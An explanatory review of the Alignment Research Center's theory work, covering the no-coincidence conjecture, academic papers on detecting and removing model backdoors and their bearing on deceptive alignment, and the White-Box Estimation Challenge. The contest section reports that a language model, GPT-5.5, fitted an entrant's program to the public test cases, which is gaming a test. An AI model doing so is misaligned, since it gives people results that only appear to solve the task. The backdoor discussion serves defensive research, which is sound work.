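ARC also risks working on what it can measure and neglecting questions that matter just as much. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano defends the order of work by saying that he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. ARC has therefore recently spent little time on how to use explanations to identify the causes of what people observe. This is reasonable if the later steps are easier once explanations exist. Xu made a similar bet in 2023, and the later steps have not become noticeably easier since.

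### What language models do

ARC's researchers rely heavily on language models, but Christiano did not say which technical tasks the models did best. Estimation problems are natural candidates, because a researcher can have a model propose an algorithm and then measure the algorithm's error and running time, though the researcher may still not learn why it works.

Christiano was more doubtful about AI's conceptual research. He warned that during a future period when AI speeds up most work but cannot yet replace people, its strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. ARC's researchers would then still have to do most of the work on the questions that have frustrated them longest, such as what counts as an unusual reason.

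## Have academic theorists taken up the conjectures?

Academic theorists have done a little work on ARC's conjectures. A few have published papers on the conjectures themselves, and others have proved related results for their own reasons. By December 2026, nobody had published a proof of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Nobody had refuted it either, since a refutation would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still unproven.

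Neyman, who presented the conjecture for ARC in 2025, had discussed it with a few professors of theoretical computer science. He told readers that many people in the field think it is false.

Dunbar and Aaronson gave the most direct academic response, restating the conjecture for random neural networks. A rare behaviour is surprising only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They showed that very wide random networks meet this condition when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU averages 0.399 and qualifies only with that amount subtracted. Theorists can now study the conjecture on networks instead of circuits, but neither version is settled.

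### A stricter checker

ARC's conjecture lets the checker wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, a figure ARC chose for convenience. A reader of the online forum LessWrong, glauberdebona, found a way to lower this figure under an extra assumption and described the method in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

A circuit is a false pass if it lacks the property P but some advice string makes the checker accept it. That advice string and an input that violates P together form a short certificate that the circuit is a false pass, so deciding whether a circuit is a false pass is an NP problem. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm can translate any NP problem into it. Some translation f therefore turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false pass.

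The new checker accepts C only if the old one accepts both C and f(C):

- If C has P, it is not a false pass, so f(C) also has P. With the right advice, the old checker accepts both.
- If C is a false pass, f(C) lacks P. The old checker rejects f(C) unless that is a false pass too.

This helps only if the translation turns some false passes into circuits that the checker rejects. The post's Reduction-Regularity assumption is that, for some fixed δ above zero, one can always find a translation that does this for at least a fraction δ of the false passes. Under this assumption, after m rounds the checker wrongly accepts at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ of the random circuits that lack P.

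Lowering the error rate this way increases the running time. If δ is ½, 14 rounds bring the error rate below one in a million, but each round runs the old checker on translated circuits, which may be much larger than the originals. If translation squares the size of a circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the bound on the running time, so a checker that took n² steps could take n^32,768 steps after 14 rounds. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed error rate ε, but the bound can grow exponentially as 1/ε increases.

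Hilton found the stronger conjecture plausible in this form, so a proof that it followed from the original would not have reduced his confidence in the original much. But he did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true. According to the post, the structure that fooled the checker might survive translation, though translating by way of another standard NP-complete problem would probably destroy it.

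The author also thought that a stronger assumption might make the running time grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Another ARC researcher pointed out that ARC's conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the researcher doubted anyone could easily show. The equivalence would hold because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a checker that fast could run with an error rate too low to allow even one mistake.

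### Random reversible circuits

ARC's argument also relies on random reversible circuits behaving like random permutations. Gay and colleagues studied this behavior because of block ciphers, which encrypt data by scrambling fixed-length strings. Engineers want these ciphers to be simple and fast, so the researchers asked how few layers of random gates are enough.

They arranged n wires in a square grid and allowed gates to act only on neighbouring wires. For any fixed number of inputs, about √n layers (ignoring logarithmic factors) make the outputs almost as random as those of a random permutation. No circuit on this grid could use far fewer layers, because wires on opposite sides need about √n layers to influence each other.

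ARC's circuits join randomly chosen wires instead. An older theorem by Brodsky and Hoory, which Gay and colleagues cite, is closer to this case. For fixed k, it requires on the order of n³ randomly placed gates. ARC's suggested circuits have n³ gates on 3n wires, which is about the size the theorem requires. However, the theorem covers a slightly different choice of gates, and the constants matter.

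No theorem of this kind can establish full pseudorandomness. An efficient test may examine any polynomial number of inputs, and making that many outputs independent would take circuits of more than polynomial size. Cryptographers have conjectured that if a permutation built from small reversible gates is close enough to random on every four inputs, no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. They know of no efficient attack on a permutation that meets this condition.

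This research supports ARC's claim that P is rare, but it has no bearing on the disputed claim that the few circuits with P have it for a reason.

Readers debated that part in the comments on ARC's post. One objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Hilton replied that a reason need not be a proof, and cited the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for statements with a convincing heuristic argument. The first reader doubted that this saved the conjecture and argued, citing the physicist Stephen Wolfram, that most true statements have no explanation shorter than checking them. Another reader sketched a version of the conjecture for transformers, in which the surprising property is a low average loss at predicting text. These exchanges clarified what ARC meant but did not lead to theorems.

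### The backdoor paper

ARC's paper on backdoors has had a more conventional academic reception. Christiano and colleagues published it in the proceedings of ITCS 2025, a theory conference, and researchers in cryptography and machine learning have cited it. Three of the citing papers study different problems from ARC's.

The closest academic work is *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed at about the same time as ARC's work on backdoors. Their method removes backdoors without detecting them.

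Their method goes back to the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find 7 + 5, the method picks a random number, say 38, and uses the program to compute 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 modulo 100. It then uses the program to add 45 and 67, which gives 12. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking a majority vote almost always gives the correct sum. Corrupting the program's answer to 7 + 5 would not help an attacker, because the method doesn't request that sum directly.

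Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain Boolean functions such as shallow decision trees. They also explained how their setting differs from ARC's:

| | ARC's game | *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of inputs | The attacker chooses it | Nature chooses it |
| Input under attack | Drawn at random | The attacker chooses it |
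| Correct labels | Match some function in the class exactly | May contain errors |
| Correctly labelled examples | Not available to the defender | Available in some versions |
| Access to the model | The defender reads its full description | The defender only runs it |
| Aim | Recover the original function's output | Give much the same answer whether or not there was a backdoor |

Goldwasser and colleagues' positive results are compatible with ARC's proof that nobody can efficiently defend general circuits. The results are hard to apply to ARC's original worry, because the defence works only when someone knows the general form of the correct answers, and nobody has a comparable description of how a chatbot should behave. Goldwasser and colleagues presented the paper in 2025 at STOC, the conference ARC had used as the standard for its matrix completion prizes.

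Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) cite ARC's game as related work in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They ask when one attack can fool every defender that has less computing power than the attacker. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task where a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that would defeat any model fixed in advance. In both settings the defender sees the suspicious input before deciding, but ARC's defender must judge someone else's model, while theirs trains its own.

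Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If training on those labels installs a secret rule for recognising triggers, then the training procedure can learn the rule, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. Attackers therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

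Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when finding the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. This result doesn't cover ARC's impossible-to-defend circuits, because their attacker chooses the function directly.

Kaneko's result is less encouraging about deceptive alignment than it first seems, even though nobody writes a deceptive model's weights by hand. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which developers would not have before the model first misbehaved. The training data would not label the trigger for the model either.

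Christiano and colleagues most wanted others to explore exactly how defending a class of functions relates to learning it, but none of the three papers sets out to answer that question.

### Heuristic estimators

In a 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, ARC researchers asked mathematicians for an estimator that accepts good heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones. Two years later, Christiano and colleagues wrote that little work outside their own line of research had tried to formalize heuristic estimation. Perhaps the closest was Terence Tao's 2012 use of the presumption of independence to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory. Neyman devoted a chapter of his doctoral thesis to heuristic estimation, but he had also co-written the 2022 paper.

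Gowers influenced ARC more clearly than ARC has influenced mathematicians, and Aaronson's work with Dunbar on the no-coincidence conjecture did not produce an estimator.

ARC's narrower questions, such as those about matrix completion and the probability of rare outputs, have drawn more response. The outsiders who worked on them did not first have to decide what an explanation is.

### Public funding

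The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has given ARC's problems their most visible institutional support. It launched a fund called *The Alignment Project* on 30 July 2025, with grants of up to £1 million and sometimes more. Among the problems it invites researchers to work on, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists three that come from ARC's work:

- Prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture.
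- Find ways to estimate the probability of rare events, including methods of purely theoretical interest.
- Find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable against backdoors but not efficiently learnable.

The first request is odd because ARC itself thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms. A more realistic project would be to propose a particular checker and look for circuits on which it fails.

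The fund's first round attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and UK AISI chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics and learning theory. The response shows wide academic interest in alignment, but not necessarily in ARC's part of it. AISI's list has ten problems on improving debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a judge, and only two under "heuristic arguments". *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges this imbalance and promises more detail on other areas in future versions.

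AISI also had earlier contact with ARC. Geoffrey Irving, who answered researchers' questions about the fund when it opened, had commented on a draft of ARC's backdoor paper. ARC's other route to academics was the problem list for the ODYSSEY conference, which began with ARC submitting its own questions.

### Why so few?

Academic theorists have had little time to take up the no-coincidence conjecture, which ARC published less than two years ago in a forum post. The backdoor paper had the advantage of appearing at a conference, and it soon drew citations from cryptographers. They were already working on backdoors, so they could compare ARC's definitions with their own.

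The conjecture offers little to a theorist who needs publishable results. Refuting it would settle P versus NP, and proving it may be impossible. Dunbar and Aaronson found useful work short of a proof or refutation by changing the setting, and glauberdebona did so by adding an assumption. The estimator problem is harder to start on because nobody has defined "spurious".

ARC has also changed what it is looking for. Replying to a detailed outside critique, Hilton was comfortable defending the search for mathematical explanations of networks rather than verbal stories, but he considered independence assumptions only a reasonable best guess. He wrote that the specific requirements for an estimator were probably too narrow and that ARC had focused on them too much. A mathematician who had spent those years trying to meet the 2022 requirements would have been working on a problem that ARC was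 moving away from.

Other AI safety theorists have their own programmes. Hilton named singular learning theory, which studies networks through the geometry of their loss, and computational mechanics, which studies how systems predict patterns. He thought researchers' basic intuitions differed too much for them to collaborate productively, and that each of these programmes had similar trouble persuading outsiders.

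## Have the methods proved useful outside ARC?

People outside ARC have used its estimation methods on random networks and improved the methods considerably. But the methods do well only when a network is wide enough for its depth, and nobody can yet use them on a large trained model. Most of the evidence comes from a contest that ARC ran in 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions.

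### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Entrants in ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge wrote programs that read the weights of a random MLP and estimated the average output of each unit in its last layer for normally distributed inputs. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC was very confident that others could improve its algorithms, and it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. Prizes totaled $50,000 in Phase 1 and $100,000 in Phase 2, and AIcrowd planned to award half of the Phase 2 money for the best score.

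A program's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget it used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. Lower scores were better. In both phases the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Plain sampling gets about the same score with anything from 6,500 to 65,000 runs, because halving the number of runs doubles the squared error but halves the multiplier.

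The organisers changed the shape of the networks from round to round:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

ARC has conjectured that the squared error of cumulant propagation is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the ratio in the last column and K is the method's order. If so, Phase 1 was the hardest round for the method and Phase 2 the easiest.

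In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to use trained networks to refine the results of ARC's third-order algorithm. ARC then made the contest's networks four times deeper, expecting this to favour entrants who went beyond basic cumulant propagation.

### Why sampling did better on deep networks

Many Phase 1 entrants went back to sampling instead. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". One entrant wrote in *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that they had spent most of their effort on the analytic part of the program, which they called "the wrong branch".

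Most of the detail comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, in which another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), used a language model to help summarise the methods that entrants had published on the contest's forum. These methods are a biased sample, because people competing for the best score had good reason not to share theirs. One entrant counted 864 submissions that had scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

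The strongest published entries chose their test inputs more carefully than plain sampling does. The contest's networks have no offsets, so doubling an input doubles every output. A program can therefore calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and average only over directions. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different sets are about 86° or 94° apart, so they cover the space very evenly. The expected error is about a third lower than with the same number of random directions paired with their opposites. The entrant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised network of infinite width, no other fixed set of this size could do noticeably better unless some directions had negative weights in the average.

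Many programs also examined the network's weights to find units that are almost always on or almost always off. They handled these units with simple formulas and devoted their computation to the others. These methods are white-box but not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because they still assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one sampling entry and one mechanistic entry. The sampling entry scored about 7 times better than plain sampling. It also used cumulants to estimate the average values at layer 9 and correct the sampled averages at the end, which lowered the error by 17.6%. The mechanistic entry scored about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling.

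The mechanistic entry still improved on ARC's own algorithms. jamesrahenry reported that it had 77% less error than the third-order version and 48% less than the fourth-order version, while using about 1/200 of the fourth-order version's computation. It re-created the most important fourth-order information at each layer instead of storing all of it. But its error was almost eight times that of the evenly spread directions on the same networks.

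*A technique census of Phase 1* collects one team's measurements of how quickly ARC's third-order algorithm deteriorates with depth. The algorithm improved accuracy 46-fold at 4 layers but only 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. These gains are probably relative to a simpler version of cumulant propagation, since Team Puffi's figures imply that at 32 layers the third-order algorithm had about 35 times the error of evenly spread directions. Successive doublings of depth multiplied the algorithm's error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. For K = 3, ARC's conjecture suggests a factor of about 8 per doubling, and Team Puffi measured an average of about 6.5. The fourth-order version needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory at 32 layers.

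An error in the estimated means passes through each layer almost undiminished, so the errors from 32 layers accumulate. Errors in different statistics also partly cancel, so they are hard to fix one at a time. When an entrant called trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a program with the true ones, the final answer became 8.5 times worse.

trim_qewas also tested how well a program would do if it knew the right statistics at every layer. With the true means and covariances, it would score about 12 times better than plain sampling. With each unit's true third and fourth cumulants as well, it would score about 80 times better. The entry that led the public board after its final rescore was about 35 times better than plain sampling, so cumulants seem to contain enough information to compete even at this depth. The difficulty is keeping them accurate from layer to layer.

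When jamesrahenry updated the census on 18 August, nobody had explained how that leading entry worked. Two entries with far better scores had disappeared from the board in the rescore, also without a technical explanation. The census therefore supports the organisers' general statement about sampling, but doesn't show which method produced the best score.

The computing budget also mattered. jamesrahenry measured the depth at which a simple analytic method stops beating plain sampling given the same amount of computation. That depth rose from less than 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At Phase 1's width and depth, the two methods were about equal. But this comparison gave sampling only about 512 runs at width 256, while the contest allowed 65,000. More runs keep reducing sampling's error, but the analytic method has an error that extra computation does not remove.

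### Wider networks in Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. They thought 16 layers would still be deep enough to cause difficulties. The change favoured ARC's approach, but it also made the networks' proportions more realistic. The language model GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128, much closer to Phase 2's than to Phase 1's.

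On 10 September, a third-order cumulant method was in tenth place out of 139 on the public board. It had about 1/56 of plain sampling's error and used a quarter of the budget, so its score was more than 200 times better. 504aldo published the method in *Everything we tried* while the contest was still running, along with 25 ideas that had failed. 504aldo, a one-person team, chose the directions and ran the experiments, while the language model Claude wrote all the code.

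The first task was to make the algorithm fit the budget. For 1,024 units, the full table of third-order cumulants has about a billion entries. ARC's compressed version avoids storing it but would still need 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo made several changes:

- **Calculate only what the next layer needs.** The next layer uses just two parts of the third-order table, a number for each unit and a 1,024 × 1,024 table for pairs of units. The pair table has to be accurate to about 2%.
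- **Compress old information.** Each layer adds its own departure from a normal distribution, and later layers carry it forward. These contributions become simpler as they travel, so the program stores the older ones in less detail. It can't drop them altogether, because that would make the error at least six times larger.
- **Re-create the fourth order.** Much of the useful fourth-order information turned out to be close to a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. Adding it halved the error at almost no cost.
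- **Multiply matrices faster.** Strassen's method, which multiplies large tables of numbers with fewer operations, helped to reduce the cost from about half of the budget to a quarter.

The scores below are relative to plain sampling in the same phase:

| Phase | Entry | Score compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Puffi, mechanistic | 2.6 times worse |
| 1 | Team Puffi, sampling with a cumulant correction | 7 times better |
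| 1 | Leader after the final public rescore, method unpublished | 35 times better |
| 2 | ARC's covariance propagation, from the starter kit | 3 times better |
| 2 | 504aldo, third-order cumulants | 220 times better |
| 2 | Leader on 10 September, method unpublished | 440 times better |

ARC's conjecture about depth and width fits this reversal. L/n was eight times smaller in Phase 2, so with K = 3 the bound on the squared error falls by a factor of 8³ = 512. Team Puffi's Phase 1 figures and 504aldo's first third-order entry imply that the error itself fell by a factor of roughly 260. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and slightly different algorithms.

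504aldo's method never runs the network it is analysing, but it is not purely deductive, because 504aldo fitted the multipliers for the fourth-order information to eight other random networks. Nobody knows why a single multiplier per layer works so well. Another entrant tested the rule and found that it held almost exactly in the first layer and hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the two of them had measured different fourth-order quantities, and corrected a mislabelled result in the original write-up. For the quantity the program uses, the fit was very close in the deeper layers.

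Other entrants soon used the published code. One counted 13 exact copies among the submissions. Another lowered the score by about 3.5% by changing one setting for Strassen's method. This is the clearest case of outsiders building on ARC's work and then on one another's.

In September the leaders' scores were about half of 504aldo's, with slightly less error and much less computation. 504aldo did not know how they did it but guessed that they had stopped tracking each layer's contribution separately. Sampling would have needed to become about 440 times more efficient to match them, and the best published sampling entry in Phase 1 had improved efficiency by a factor of 7. The leaders were therefore probably analysing the weights, though not necessarily with cumulants.

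These standings are from five weeks before submissions closed on 17 October, and the public leaderboard did not decide the prizes. AIcrowd's rules called for a final run of each team's chosen program on new networks, and the winners were due on 15 November. The organisers also planned a report classifying the methods and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in December.

### What the contest says about language models

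ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much the models could do on a problem with a clear numerical target. Many entrants relied on them for most of the work. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, had not edited any code by hand.

At least four teams built the set of 66,048 directions, but the 82-page report suggests that entrants may have been converging on similar designs because they were using similar language models. The teams' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The models also took shortcuts. An audit by a second language model showed one entrant that GPT-5.5 had been fitting its program to the public test cases.

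People also found shortcuts in the scoring. One entrant disclosed that the software for counting operations counted only about half as many as it should have for some calculations, and did not select the submission that had benefited from the error. In Phase 2, AIcrowd prohibited all computation outside the counting software and limited the time programs could spend on anything else.

The prizes for algorithmic contributions were meant to reward understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) told entrants to label any explanation from a language model that they had not checked. It also planned to award the prizes for the mechanistic ideas that most improved performance over known methods, so a program could win without the best score. 504aldo's list of failures may help ARC's understanding because it includes measurements for methods that other researchers would probably have tried, such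 as dropping old contributions or using sampling to correct the cumulant estimate.

### Help from an OpenAI model

On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. The result came from a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. OpenAI was helping ARC with a theoretical question, and was not using ARC's estimators to check its own models.

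ARC's stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimate can always do slightly better than sampling, not only match it. To see what "slightly" means, suppose we add up the expected squared error after one run, after two runs, and so on. For sampling the total is

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

where σ² is the variance of the output. This sum has no limit, although it grows very slowly. It passes 14σ² after a million runs and 21σ² after a billion. If the error after N runs fell in proportion to 1/(N(ln N)²) instead of 1/N, the total would be finite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total.

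The improvement is too small to matter much in practice, but ARC had another use for it. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, and AI systems are much better at working towards formal targets. If a finite total had been a reliable substitute for "mechanistic", ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimators that had one. The substitute was imperfect even before the refutation, because methods that spread their test inputs evenly, as many Phase 1 entries did, often have a finite total too but are not mechanistic.

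ARC found mechanistic estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula, in which each clause has k variables. OpenAI's counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof checker Lean, shows that this is not always possible. The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm looks up information, not how long it runs. Extending it to running time may require assuming that some problem is hard to compute, but Hilton and colleagues consider the original conjecture very likely false.

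They had worked on it for about six months and were about to publish when the counterexample arrived. The project took around a person-year from ARC's researchers and visitors. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because there was a good chance that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem for them. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

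The refutation does not disprove the matching sampling principle, because matching sampling is a weaker requirement than beating sampling. Hilton and colleagues lowered their confidence in the principle only a little. They were more discouraged about finding a simple formal substitute for it, so outsiders and AI systems will still have to rely on ARC's judgement about which methods count as mechanistic.

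### Use on trained models

The average output of a random network has no practical use in itself, and entrants worked on estimating it because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had set the problem and offered prizes. The methods would be useful in practice if they could estimate how often a trained model does something harmful and help train it to do so less, as ARC plans. ARC has no tool for this to offer companies yet. When it announced the contest, it described even the first step, finding good methods for random networks, as incomplete.

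Some of the methods have failed a fair test. Existing versions of cumulant propagation do worse than good sampling on random networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. ARC's early attempts to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models also did worse than importance sampling. For large trained networks, there is no complete mechanistic method to test, so the lack of practical use shows that the research is unfinished, but not whether its goal can be reached.

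Two entrants told ARC that a contest about trained networks would have interested them more. ARC agreed that trained networks were the real goal but thought such a contest would be hard to design. Entrants could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers from the weights, and ARC conceded that mechanistic methods would have great difficulty beating it. Such a program might be more useful to a company than mechanistic methods in familiar situations, but it would be a poor guide to behaviour that its training examples did not include.

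One of the two entrants also asked what evidence supported ARC's plan to start with random networks and then follow the changes that training makes. ARC cited cases where the matching sampling principle appears to hold, the lack of compelling counterexamples, and abstract philosophical arguments. It also argued that trained networks contain all the messiness of random ones, plus richer structure. Researchers who analyze the parts of trained networks often can say only that something complicated happens, and they can't tell whether it matters. But one reply to ARC suggested that the unexplained part of a trained network may have more structure than random noise. If so, methods developed for random weights might not handle it.

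In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team works on particular safety problems and judges its methods by whether they help, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. ARC has no results showing that its methods help with such problems. It now also judges its methods by measured performance, but on networks that are random or tiny.

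ARC released AlgZoo, its collection of tiny trained networks, in response to the debate between this pragmatic approach and more ambitious ones. It thought researchers on the ambitious side had put too much work into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It did not think anyone in the field was close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models.
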